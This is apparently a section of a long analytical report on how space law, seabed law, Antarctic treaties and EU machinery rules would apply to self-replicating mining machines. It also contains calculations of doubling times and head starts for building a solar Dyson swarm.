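A UN official added Brazil to this list in a lecture covered by the Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026).

None of the four laws listed limits the tonnage or rate of digging. Japan's comes closest, because a company that dug outside its approved place or period might not own the material. Under the American law, a company owns a resource once it obtains it, so the lunar company would own nothing on the asteroid at the start and would acquire more every year without filing a claim.

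This resembles the right of capture, under which an oil company owns whatever comes up its well, even if the oil has drained from under a neighbour's land. Each company therefore has a reason to pump as fast as it can. In the early 1930s so many companies drilled in the East Texas oilfield that the state limited how much they could pump. *Resource extraction in outer space* applies the right of capture, among other mining concepts, to a 2023 NASA contract with TransAstra for an inflatable bag to enclose an object in space. Space law also lets miners keep what they capture, but no authority can limit their output.

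The paper's other comparison is with the US General Mining Law of 1872, which limits a claim along a vein of ore to 1,500 by 600 feet, about eight hectares, but lets a miner hold any number of claims. This limit would do little to restrain a system that added a claim each time it copied itself.

### Can anyone own the rock?

Other countries do not have to accept that these national laws are compatible with Article II. Chatzipanagiotis sets out two opposing views.

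On one view, Article II covers a celestial body and everything in it, so nobody can own the resources. Supporters of this view include the judge Manfred Lachs and the space lawyers Steven Freeland and Ram Jakhu. The best argument for it is that a celestial body consists of its material, so someone who owns all the rock in an asteroid has in practice appropriated the asteroid.

The other view is that Article II only concerns territory, and that the freedom of use in Article I covers resources because the treaty never mentions them. The board of the International Institute of Space Law took this position in 2015, reasoning that the treaty does not clearly prohibit taking resources. Supporters often compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. In Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times article, Hussein Badreddine,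 a space lawyer at the University of Sydney, makes a similar argument using seabed mining. But an international authority controls seabed mining, so the comparison supports extraction under shared rules better than extraction by whoever arrives.

The second view is probably winning. Antena 3 reports that it is gaining ground among space lawyers, and the signatories of the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, have endorsed it. The International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* reports the objection that the accords break the spirit of the 1967 treaty, favour American mining interests and bypass the United Nations. Bleddyn Bowen, a professor of astropolitics at Durham University, told the New York Times that the stakes had not been high enough to force a solution and that everyone was content with the grey area for now.

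The comparison between space mining and fishing on the high seas is weaker for a mine that could use up a whole asteroid, because fishing leaves the sea in place and fish reproduce. Even the Artemis Accords state only that extraction does not "inherently" constitute national appropriation, which leaves room to argue that some extraction does, most obviously the removal of an entire celestial body.

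### Ownership of a machine made from asteroid rock

Nearly everything this mine makes is another machine, so owning the robots matters more to the company than owning the material it mines. Chatzipanagiotis asks whether making a new object could by itself create ownership, and so avoid the ban on national appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

Many national legal systems have a rule called accession, which dates back to Roman law. Under it, a tailor who turns someone else's cloth into a dress may become the owner of the dress and owe compensation for the cloth. The new object usually has to be worth substantially more than the material. A mining robot built from asteroid material easily meets that requirement, but a paving slab of melted rock might not.

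International courts can apply "general principles of law", which are rules common to most national systems. If accession were one of them, the company might own each robot without ever having owned the rock. Chatzipanagiotis concludes that it is not, for several reasons:

- General principles mainly fill gaps left by treaties and custom. If Article II covers resources, there is no gap, and the article prevails because it is the more specific rule.
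- If Article II does not cover resources, the company has no prohibition to get round.
- National systems disagree about how much value the maker must add and whether the maker must act in good faith.
- Between States, the rule would reward whoever took material first and worked on it, which would cause disputes.

If Article II does cover resources, international law does not recognise the company as the owner of the robots, even though it controls them in every practical way. Chatzipanagiotis suggests that a court could, on grounds of fairness, grant the company an exclusive right to use or lease the robots, but not to sell them. The company could then keep running its lunar mine.

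Accession also assumes that somebody made the object. Von der Dunk observes in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* that the law has always addressed humans and treated technology as something they use, an assumption that advanced AI makes doubtful. A court would probably still treat the company as the maker, just as the owner of an automated car plant owns the cars. But each robot's ownership would depend on who owned the machine that built it, so if the company did not own the first copy, its claim to all of that copy's descendants would have the same problem.

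Chatzipanagiotis's long-term solution is an international organisation that would sell tradable mining licences, either for a lump sum or for a share of the profits. Neither payment suits a self-replicating mine. A lump sum paid at the start would be the same for ten factories as for 100,000. A share of profits would bring in little while the mine used all its output to build more machines, even though it would be depleting the asteroid during that time. A fee for each tonne processed would work better because payments would rise in proportion to the amount mined.

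### Safety zones that multiply

The Artemis Accords, which NASA and the US State Department launched in 2020, are not legally binding. On 28 October 2026, Vietnam became the 78th country to sign them (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026) puts membership at nearly two-thirds of the countries that signed the Outer Space Treaty. China and Russia have not joined.

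The Artemis Accords introduce safety zones, areas around an operation where others are asked to give notice and coordinate to avoid interference. A zone does not give its holder title or a right to keep others out, and signatories must still respect free access. A zone's size should reflect the operation and rest on accepted engineering principles. The signatory should adjust the zone if the operation changes, and the zone ends when the operation does. These rules make sense for a landing or a drilling campaign, but a self-replicating mine has no planned end, and every copy could justify a larger zone.

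The accords apply directly to government space agencies' work, so a purely private mine would have a zone under them only if its government extended the practice to companies. The signatories have not agreed on a size for a zone. The Emirati minister Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi said that zones "could be small, could be big" and that harmful interference was also hard to define, according to *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies*. Dooren reports that signatories have since agreed on recommendations for non-interference.

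Suppose that every machine gets a zone of one square kilometre and that no zones overlap. If A is the area of the ground and z is the area of one zone, the number of doublings needed to cover the ground, starting from one machine, is

n = log₂(A / z)

| Ground | Approximate area (km²) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The one-kilometre asteroid | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Shackleton crater, at the lunar south pole | 350 | 8.5 |
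| Permanently shadowed ground near the lunar poles | 30,000 | 14.9 |
| The whole Moon | 38 million | 25.2 |

With a doubling time of one year, zones would cover the whole Moon in about 25 years, and the permanently shadowed ground, where ice is most likely, about ten years earlier. The shadowed area in the table is a round figure, and nobody knows how much of it contains ice worth mining. If only a tenth did, the zones would cover it in fewer than 12 doublings. The first conflicts are also likely on the shadowed ground, since the United States and China both plan bases near the south pole. The UN official in the Daily Tribune's report warned that the areas countries want to use on the Moon are limited in size.

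Cutting each zone to a tenth of its size would delay full coverage by only 3.3 doublings. Allowing one zone around the whole site, instead of one around each machine, would help much more. A zone of one square kilometre extends about 500 metres beyond the edge of a 120-metre factory. Separate, non-overlapping zones for 1,024 factories would cover 1,024 square kilometres. If the factories stood side by side in a rough circle, with one 500-metre margin around them all, the zone would cover only about 18 square kilometres. A real site would be larger because it would need pits and roads, but its zone would still be far smaller than 1,024 separate ones. The difference in area also gives the company a reason to scatter its machines, so a rule on zones should specify how closely the machines have to work together.

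If one company's zones covered the Moon, another country could still legally land anywhere, but it would have to deal with that company wherever it went. On the small asteroid, the zones would cover the whole surface in the second year, long before the factories filled it.

### The Moon Agreement's postponed rules

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to deal with mining before it became a practical problem. It covers the asteroid because it applies to other bodies in the solar system as well as the Moon. It calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and bars anyone from owning resources still in the ground. The parties agree to set up an international regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible". The regime's purposes include orderly development of the resources and equitable sharing of the benefits.

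Waiting to negotiate until exploitation is nearly feasible makes sense for an ordinary mine, because negotiators will know more about the technology and the industry will still take decades to grow. Waiting that long is risky with a self-replicating mine, because exploitation arguably becomes feasible when someone can build a working seed factory, which may be only months before its launch. If the talks then took ten years, the asteroid would have 1,024 factories when they ended.

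Two other provisions come close to limiting how much a mine can take. A party doing scientific work may use lunar materials "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions", and a party that builds a station may use only the area the station needs. Both limits depend on need, and the operator of a system designed to grow can always claim that it needs more. The limit on quantities also covers only scientific investigations, so it does not apply to this mine.

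Only 17 countries have accepted the agreement, according to Antena 3. The United States and the other major space powers stayed out because they did not want to share technology or future profits. The company could therefore avoid the agreement by operating from the United States.

### The UN working group's draft

The major space powers might accept the recommended principles that the UN working group on space resources hopes to finish in 2027. If the group's parent body, the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, agrees by consensus, the General Assembly could then adopt the principles as a resolution, according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* from the UN's space office (UNOOSA).

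The latest text is a consolidated draft from September 2026. The group's chair, Steven Freeland, prepared it by selecting, combining or removing earlier alternatives. His earlier commentary supported the stricter reading of Article II. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, calls the principles non-binding but thinks they may become the foundation of international law on space resources. States are still negotiating the draft, with up to six meetings planned before the legal subcommittee's session in April 2027.

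An earlier version, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025), separated provisions with broad support among governments from those without it. The supported part repeated free use and non-appropriation. It also extended due regard to States that cannot yet mine in space "but may wish to do so in the future". That would help Japan considerably, because the company could no longer argue that nobody else had an interest in the asteroid when it started mining. States would also have to restore the areas they had mined, as far as practicable, but this would have little effect if the asteroid no longer existed.

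The provisions without broad support were the ones that mattered most to a growing mine:

- Extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation.
- States may declare temporary safety zones.
- States must avoid depleting the resources of an area or destroying a celestial body.
- States must consult others before starting work that might interfere with them.

Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the extraction clause still lacked agreement in October 2025. The depletion clause is the only one that directly addresses what this mine does, but it sets no threshold for how much of the rock must be removed to count as depletion. With yearly doubling, the mine would reach a 90% threshold just over three years after a 10% threshold.

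The July draft would also have required States to report the nature, locations and results of their mining. It did not specifically require them to report the number of machines or the rate of growth, although "results" could include both. A list of possible future work included a register of objects built in space from space resources. Such a register would give other countries at least a rough count of the copies.

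Luxembourg and the Netherlands' *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024) presents the Hague working group's proposals to the UN group. They include priority rights to a deposit, for a maximum time and over a maximum area. If these limits applied to the operator as a whole, the mine could not enlarge its rights just by making more machines.

It is unclear how much the large powers would accept. Xinhua's *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026) calls for equitable access for all States, describes existing space law as increasingly out of date, and opposes using domestic law to create barriers to other countries' space activities. The same autumn, President Trump posted "The Moon Is Ours" on social media, which Hindustan Times pointed out is legally wrong. Because the committee works by consensus, a country that already had a growing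 mine could block a limit on growth.

### What the Japanese expedition could demand

When the Japanese lander arrives in the ninth year, the law gives it different answers about title, extraction and occupation.

| | Position under the Outer Space Treaty | Limit on quantity | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title to the ground | Nobody can acquire it | Absolute: no amount is allowed | None needed |
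| Extraction | Lawful on the view that is gaining ground | None, unless a national licence sets one | None, unless a national licence sets one |
| Physical occupation | Lawful if it respects free access and due regard | No fixed area | None |

The complete ban on title gives Japan limited help because the company has never claimed to own any part of the asteroid. Japan also has a weak case against the extraction, which has so far used only about 0.2% of the rock.

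Japan's best argument is that the factories have made landing impossible, although Article I provides for free access to all areas. Japan could ask the United States to have the company clear a landing site, and could argue that filling the last free ground after Japan announced its mission showed no regard for Japanese interests. The United States might well agree, since moving a few factories would be far less trouble than a diplomatic dispute. But a landing site would still leave Japan with a comparatively small mine. If a Japanese seed factory started in the ninth year and also doubled annually, the American system would remain about 500 times larger.

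Japan would have a stronger position if it had landed a small probe in the second year. The company would then have had to avoid harmful interference with an existing activity, and the United States would have had to consult Japan about expansion towards the probe. A cheap probe could therefore protect ground that a plan alone might not. Other countries might respond by landing probes on every promising asteroid, just to have an activity there to protect.

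## Self-replicating machines on Earth: factories, the seabed and Antarctica

On Earth, self-replicating machines would almost always stand on ground that a government or an international body controls, whereas the asteroid mine could expand without permission because no authority controls the asteroid. Nobody wrote the rules on Earth with such machines in mind, and no court has applied them to one, so any account of how they would apply is an inference.

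### A quarry that fills with factories

Suppose a Spanish quarry company buys a 100-tonne seed factory from a German manufacturer and lets it double every year, using rock from the quarry. The legal status of a copy, which is uncertain on the Moon, hardly matters in this case because Spanish property, planning, mining, pollution and workplace-safety law applies to any machine in Spain, whoever or whatever built it. If the factories spread onto a neighbour's land, the neighbour can sue and the police can enforce the judgment.

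Quarry permits commonly set a boundary, a closing date and a maximum tonnage per year. The tonnage limit has the largest effect on a growing system. If each copy takes 4,500 tonnes of rock, as on the asteroid, a permit for 500,000 tonnes a year allows at most 111 copies a year. The company would reach that limit in the eighth year, and growth would then be linear. After 20 years it would have 1,571 factories instead of 1,048,576.

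EU law also requires an environmental impact assessment for every quarry or open-cast mine larger than 25 hectares. A single factory covers just over one hectare, so a site could start below the threshold and pass it in the fifth year, when 32 factories would cover 36 hectares. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1999 that developers must not escape assessment by splitting a project into small pieces. Spanish officials could therefore reasonably insist on assessing the planned growth before the first factory starts.

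In November 2026, American judge Jill Otake applied similar reasoning to seabed leases in US waters near the Northern Mariana Islands. She ruled that officials had violated the Endangered Species Act by considering only the preliminary work and not the mining that would follow, according to Samoa News' *Judge rules Marianas seabed mining lease assessment violates Endangered Species Act*. Assessing a seed factory without its copies would be much the same mistake. But Otake did not cancel the lease sale, and the government had gone ahead with a sale near American Samoa after she found the same flaw there.

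### Who counts as the manufacturer

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Machines must meet its safety requirements before anyone sells them or puts them into service, according to EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The quarry company puts its copies into service without selling them, so the copies would have to meet the requirements too.

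The Spanish company would very probably count as the manufacturer of every copy, even those no employee ordered. Under the regulation, a manufacturer is a person or a company, so the parent machine cannot be one, and the definition includes those who make machinery for their own use. The company would have to assess the risks, keep technical documentation, give each machine a CE mark and a serial or batch number, and sign a declaration that the machine complies. It could reuse the paperwork for identical machines, but it would have to check for copying errors to know that they were identical.

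Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely. The space treaties contain no such requirement.

The rules for the AI inside the machines are less settled. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a Social Europe opinion piece that opposes the change, the amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. A factory that started copying itself in January 2027 could therefore double once before those safeguards existed.

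If a copy injures someone, the revised Product Liability Directive helps to determine who pays. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If a third-generation loader breaks a hiker's leg, she has to show that the loader was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided that she shows it is likely.

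The hiker could claim against the Spanish company, because this directive also treats someone who makes a product for their own use as its manufacturer. She might also have a claim against the German firm, because the directive counts software as a product, along with "digital manufacturing files", the templates that automated tools follow to make an object. A self-replicating machine's building instructions fit that description closely. If the fault first appeared during copying, the German firm would argue that its instructions were sound when it sold them. The hiker could reply that a factory that makes dangerous copies is itself defective.

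Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work. The owner of a wrecked excavator in the next quarry, the nearest equivalent of the Japanese rover, would have to rely on Spain's ordinary liability law. Claims also normally expire ten years after a product goes on sale or into use. Each copy would have its own ten years, but the German firm could argue that its period began when it sold the seed factory. If that argument succeeded, the firm's liability would end when the quarry had 461 machines and was still adding 111 a year.

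### Rationing the deep seabed

Among places beyond national territory, the deep seabed comes closest to having a system for rationing a common resource. The Law of the Sea Convention bars States from claiming any part of the international seabed or its minerals, much as Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars claims to the Moon. But the convention also created the International Seabed Authority, which must "organize, regulate, and control" mining there, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). A company needs a contract with the Authority and a State to sponsor it, and it owns the minerals only after recovering them under those rules.

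The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001, and its regulations limit the area each contract covers. Contractors also have to give up part of that area during exploration, before any commercial mining. The last column below shows how many times a system starting from one machine could double before it filled the remaining area at one machine per square kilometre.

| Deposit | Largest exploration area (km²) | Area left after relinquishment (km²) | Doublings to fill it |
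|---|---|---|---|
| Polymetallic nodules, lumps of ore lying on the seabed | 150,000 | 75,000 | 16.2 |
| Sulphides from hydrothermal vents | 10,000 | 2,500 | 11.3 |
| Cobalt-rich crusts on seamounts | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Contractors do hand back parts of their areas. In July 2026 the Authority's Council noted that South Korea had relinquished a third of a crust area and a German federal institute three-quarters of a sulphide area. Adding machines also does not change a contract's boundary, which makes it firmer than a safety zone, which an operator can argue for enlarging as its operation grows. However, an area limit does not slow growth before the area is full, and filling a nodule area would take 16 years.

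The Authority also normally requires an applicant for nodules to propose enough seabed for two mines of equal estimated value, and it reserves one half for developing countries and for the Enterprise, its own future mining arm. A developing country that arrived in the ninth year would therefore still have somewhere to mine. The Authority cannot approve a new nodule contract for a State that already sponsors contracts covering 2% of the unreserved seabed. Because this limit applies to each State, setting up more companies would not avoid it.

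The 1982 convention also limited the rate of mining. It tied total nickel production from the seabed to growth in world demand, and an operator that wanted to exceed its authorised output by more than 8% in a year would have had to negotiate with the Authority. A system that doubled its output every year would have broken that limit in its first year. Industrial countries objected to the convention's mining rules, and a 1994 agreement cancelled the production limits before anyone had mined anything.

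Delegates are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. The latest talks covered two trials that companies might have to carry out. In test mining, a contractor would try its equipment on a reduced scale before applying to mine. In pilot mining, it would test the full production system before commercial work began. Similar trials for a seed factory could involve building a few copies under supervision and then waiting for permission to continue. But a pilot with ten machines would reveal little about faults that appear once in a million copies.

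The sponsoring State has to make sure that its contractor complies. In a 2011 opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated this mainly as a duty of due diligence. A State that has passed suitable laws and enforced them properly is not liable for damage that its contractor still causes. This rule is close to Pedrazzi's minority view of responsibility in space, and it could leave a victim unpaid if the contractor couldn't pay.

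Delegates have also not agreed on what "effective control" of a contractor means. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* describes a debate about ownership, voting rights, financing and who influences key decisions. These all concern control over the company, but for self-replicating machines the Authority would also have to ask whether the company controls the machines.

A seabed system would probably be easier to stop than a lunar one. No useful sunlight reaches the bottom of the deep ocean, so unless the machines found another source of energy, someone would have to supply power from the surface and could cut it off.

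### The American route around the Authority

The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. Its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress meant it as an interim measure while countries negotiated the convention. The law was little used until April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining.

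The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then applied to NOAA through a new American subsidiary. It wants to mine nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The main steps since then have been these:

- **January 2026.** NOAA allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company did so the next day and raised its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).
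- **May 2026.** NOAA certified the company's separate application to explore another area, meaning that the company was eligible for a licence. A letter to the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026) makes clear that NOAA had not yet decided whether to issue one.
- **August 2026.** NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) opened the combined application to public comment and scheduled a hearing for 13 October.
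- **September 2026.** Conservation groups sued over the May certification, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

In early December 2026 the company was still waiting for a decision on its combined application, which it had said it expected by the middle of the month (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That decision is probably about certification, not the permit itself. A NOAA official promised a first certification for commercial mining within two months and a first permit within 12 (van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*). After certification, NOAA still has to publish a draft environmental impact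 statement, take comments and make a final decision (Canadian Mining Journal, *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*).

Other companies have followed. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its exploration application complete and planned to decide on certification by the end of March 2027. The application covers about 147,000 square kilometres, close to the Authority's limit for a nodule contract. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (Alberts and Alegría) found that in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, companies have sought or received American rights to about half as much seabed as the Authority has designated for mining. Most of the applications arrived within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing contracts for 25 years. Some of the areas overlap with the Authority's contract areas and with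 seabed it has reserved for developing countries.

NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, subject to "reasonable regard" for other States. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, has warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. Under the American position, the rule for the seabed would be almost the same as for an asteroid, where anyone may start work with due regard for others. The limit on area would also be looser, because the 1980 act says a mining area should be large enough for the company's planned production over 20 years. A company that planned to double its machines every year could therefore justify asking for far more seabed.

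The Authority has had trouble responding even to companies it has contracts with. In January 2026 it asked 21 contractors about possible breaches of their obligations, including the duty to respect the convention's system. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, sponsored by Tonga and Naoero (Nauru), challenged the inquiry. On 18 July the Seabed Disputes Chamber ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026). Contractors should be able to defend themselves, but the inquiry had already taken six months without reaching a finding, long enough for a self-replicating system that doubles every year to grow by 41%.

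### Antarctica's ban on mining

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and three of the claims overlap. While the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is in force, no activity there can support or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. Self-replicating factories would therefore not give their owner's country a claim or strengthen one it already has, however far they spread.

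The environmental protocol of 1991 goes further and prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. Governments had first negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but Australia and France refused to join it and it never took effect. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted the ban. It has no expiry date, although people often assume it ends in 2048. From that year, any country with voting rights can call a conference to review it, but lifting it would require binding rules on mining and the agreement of all 26 countries that had voting rights in 1991.

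A complete ban is easier to check than a cap, because even one factory built from Antarctic rock for commercial use would breach the ban. Any country with voting rights can inspect all stations and equipment in Antarctica at any time. On the Moon, by contrast, a visiting State has to give reasonable notice and allow similar visits in return.

The exceptions would still cause arguments. A research team might test a seed factory in Antarctica because the cold, dry ground is somewhat like the Moon. One copy could plausibly count as research, but a hundred would be hard to defend. When governments adopted the protocol, they also agreed that harvesting ice was not mineral activity. A similar exception on the Moon would exempt ice, the resource countries are most likely to compete for there.

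The protocol requires an environmental assessment before any activity it allows and before any change in that activity, including an increase in its intensity. On the asteroid, Japan could only argue that each doubling was a new activity, but in Antarctica the operator would have to assess the increase whether or not it counted as new.

### What these rules limit

| Rules | Area | Rate | Assessment before expansion | Prohibition |
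|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical quarry permit | Fixed boundary | Often a yearly tonnage | Required for large sites | None within the permit |
| Seabed Authority | Fixed for each contract | Cancelled in 1994 | Required, but mining rules are unfinished | Claims to the seabed |
| US seabed law | Depends on planned production | No general limit | Environmental impact statement | None for licensed companies |
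| Antarctic treaties | No mining area allowed | No mining allowed | Required, including for increases | Mining and new claims |
| Outer Space Treaty | None | None | Consultation if harmful interference is likely | Appropriation |

A rate limit, such as a cap on yearly tonnage, stops a self-replicating system from doubling, while an area limit does not slow its growth until the area is full. Halving the area only means that the system fills it one doubling time sooner. Among these rules, only ordinary quarry permits have a rate limit in force, which a single government can set and check by weighing trucks. Governments also agreed on a rate limit for the seabed but gave it up to bring in the industrial countries, and the United States still did not join.

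## What a head start is worth in building a solar swarm

A government can stop factories from doubling by refusing a quarry permit, but no government controls the orbits around the Sun, and a company that filled them with solar collectors would have far more room to grow. A very large number of these collectors would form a Dyson swarm. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 21 trillion times as much power as people now use, so whoever built even a small part of a swarm first could have far more power than everyone on Earth uses. How far ahead the first builder would stay depends on how fast the system doubles and on the builder's head start, which is the time between its launch of a growing system and the second builder's.

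The closest projects to a solar swarm now under way are data centres in Earth orbit. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an article by the Oxford research group Forethought, mentions SpaceX's application for up to a million satellites and a Chinese constellation with 12 in operation. Factories on Earth make all of these satellites. Very little research exists on how hard a solar swarm would be to build, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026).

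### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who wanted enough energy to send self-replicating probes to other galaxies. Their robots mine Mercury and turn the material into thin mirrors, which orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. The power goes back to Mercury to run more mining, which makes more mirrors. The model has five assumptions:

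- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as useful power.
- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the power lifts material off the planet. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, the robots take Mercury completely apart in 31 years and 85 days, and remove most of its mass in the last four years. The last collectors need another five years to reach their orbits, so the whole project takes about 36 years.

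The swarm's doubling time is much shorter than the five-year delay because each collector powers the production of many more. One square metre of collector supplies about 3,000 watts after losses. A tenth of that power lifts roughly a tonne of rock a year, and half of the rock makes about 130 square metres of new collector, which arrives after the delay. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm of 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres takes about 55 doublings, or an average of one every eight months over 36 years.

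Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works. That is true of many errors in the inputs. Starting with an array a thousand times smaller would add only ten doublings, or under seven years. But the model tracks energy and raw material, not the excavators, refineries and launchers that would have to multiply along with the collectors. For these machines, Armstrong and Sandberg rely on a general assumption that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new factories.

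*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) gives a slower estimate, in which a swarm built from Mars would start in the late 2030s and by 2090 would supply about as much power as the Earth uses. Armstrong and Sandberg's first array would reach that level after 12 or 13 doublings. The Mars estimate assumed that a large spacecraft would land on Mars in 2024, which did not happen.

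### The heat problem

Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core but leave heat out of the timetable, which is a serious omission. Lifting the whole planet takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If that is a tenth of the energy supplied, the other nine-tenths is about 1.6 × 10^31 joules, most of it in the last four years. If all of that became heat at Mercury's surface, the surface would have to reach roughly 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even 1% of it would make the surface hot enough to boil iron.

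If Mercury's surface were at 1,000 K, hot enough to glow red, it could radiate about 4 × 10^18 watts. The collectors would send Mercury that much power after about 30 of the 55 doublings, some 20 years into the project. From then on, heat would limit the mining, and growth would be roughly linear. The robots could avoid this limit by doing most of the refining elsewhere or by mining many small asteroids, which have more surface area for their mass.

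The 31-year figure for a complete swarm is therefore probably far too short. The estimate for the first 20 years is less affected, and by year 20 the owner would already have roughly 200,000 times as much power as people use today. A country would not need a complete swarm to be far ahead of its rivals.

### Two swarms with the same doubling time

Suppose that the United States and China launch identical seed factories to build collectors, and that China launches later. Both systems double in a time T, and L is the length of the American head start. After a time t, the American system has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) and the Chinese one by 2^((t−L)/T). The ratio between them is

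2^(t/T) ÷ 2^((t−L)/T) = 2^(L/T)

The time t cancels out, so the American system stays the same number of times larger for as long as both keep doubling.

| Head start | Ratio if T is one month | Ratio if T is one year | Ratio if T is five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64 | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 4,096 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2 years | 17 million | 4 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 1.2 × 10^18 | 32 | 2 |

A year's delay hardly matters if a swarm doubles every five years, but it is practically impossible to make up if the swarm doubles every month. At the eight-month doubling time implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, a swarm with a one-year head start would be nearly three times as large as its rival.

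China could make up for lost time with a larger first shipment, but it would have to send 2^(L/T) times as much equipment. Two things would change the ratio without any extra effort by China:

- **Faster doubling.** If both systems speed up as the technology improves, the ratio rises. A one-year head start gives a ratio of 2 while the systems double every year, but 16 once they double every three months.
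- **Limits on growth.** If heat or a shortage of material makes growth linear, the ratio falls. Once the two systems are adding collectors at the same steady rate, the United States is only a fixed number of years ahead, which matters less and less over time.

### Estimates of the doubling time

The best available estimates of T are for robots on Earth and assume that AI can already do the work of people.

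Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two rough estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The first uses American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. They shorten the estimate to about a year or less, mainly because automated factories could run day and night and very capable AI could manage them better.

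The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did six times the work of a labourer earning $40,000 a year would do so in five months. But robots multiplying that fast would also need new factories, which take time and money to build. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year or less, though they give this method less weight.

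They expect growth to speed up later. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, robots would double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Eventually the doubling time might fall to days or weeks, as it does for fruit flies and rats. Epoch AI considers that comparison weak evidence on its own. The comparison shows that small, complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but robots, unlike rats, would have to make steel.

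Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used much more detailed data in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He started from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added data on each industry's equipment. He then applied a method of von Neumann's for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. In a simplified form,

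x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the yearly output of each industry, A gives the goods that production uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. The goal is to find the mix of industries that maximizes the growth rate, g. With only one industry, a factory worth $100 million that makes $100 million of goods a year, and uses up $50 million of them in production and repairs, can grow by 50% a year.

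Binder assumed that robots and computers replace all human labour but that technology otherwise stays as it is. A robot costs $30,000 in his main version. He then added complications one at a time:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with wartime-style shifts (years) | Doubling time with no downtime at all (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 | 0.55 |
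| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus time to build factories and equipment | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus some consumption by people | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would fall somewhere between the two columns. It would also need several years to get going, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the plainer version of the argument, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

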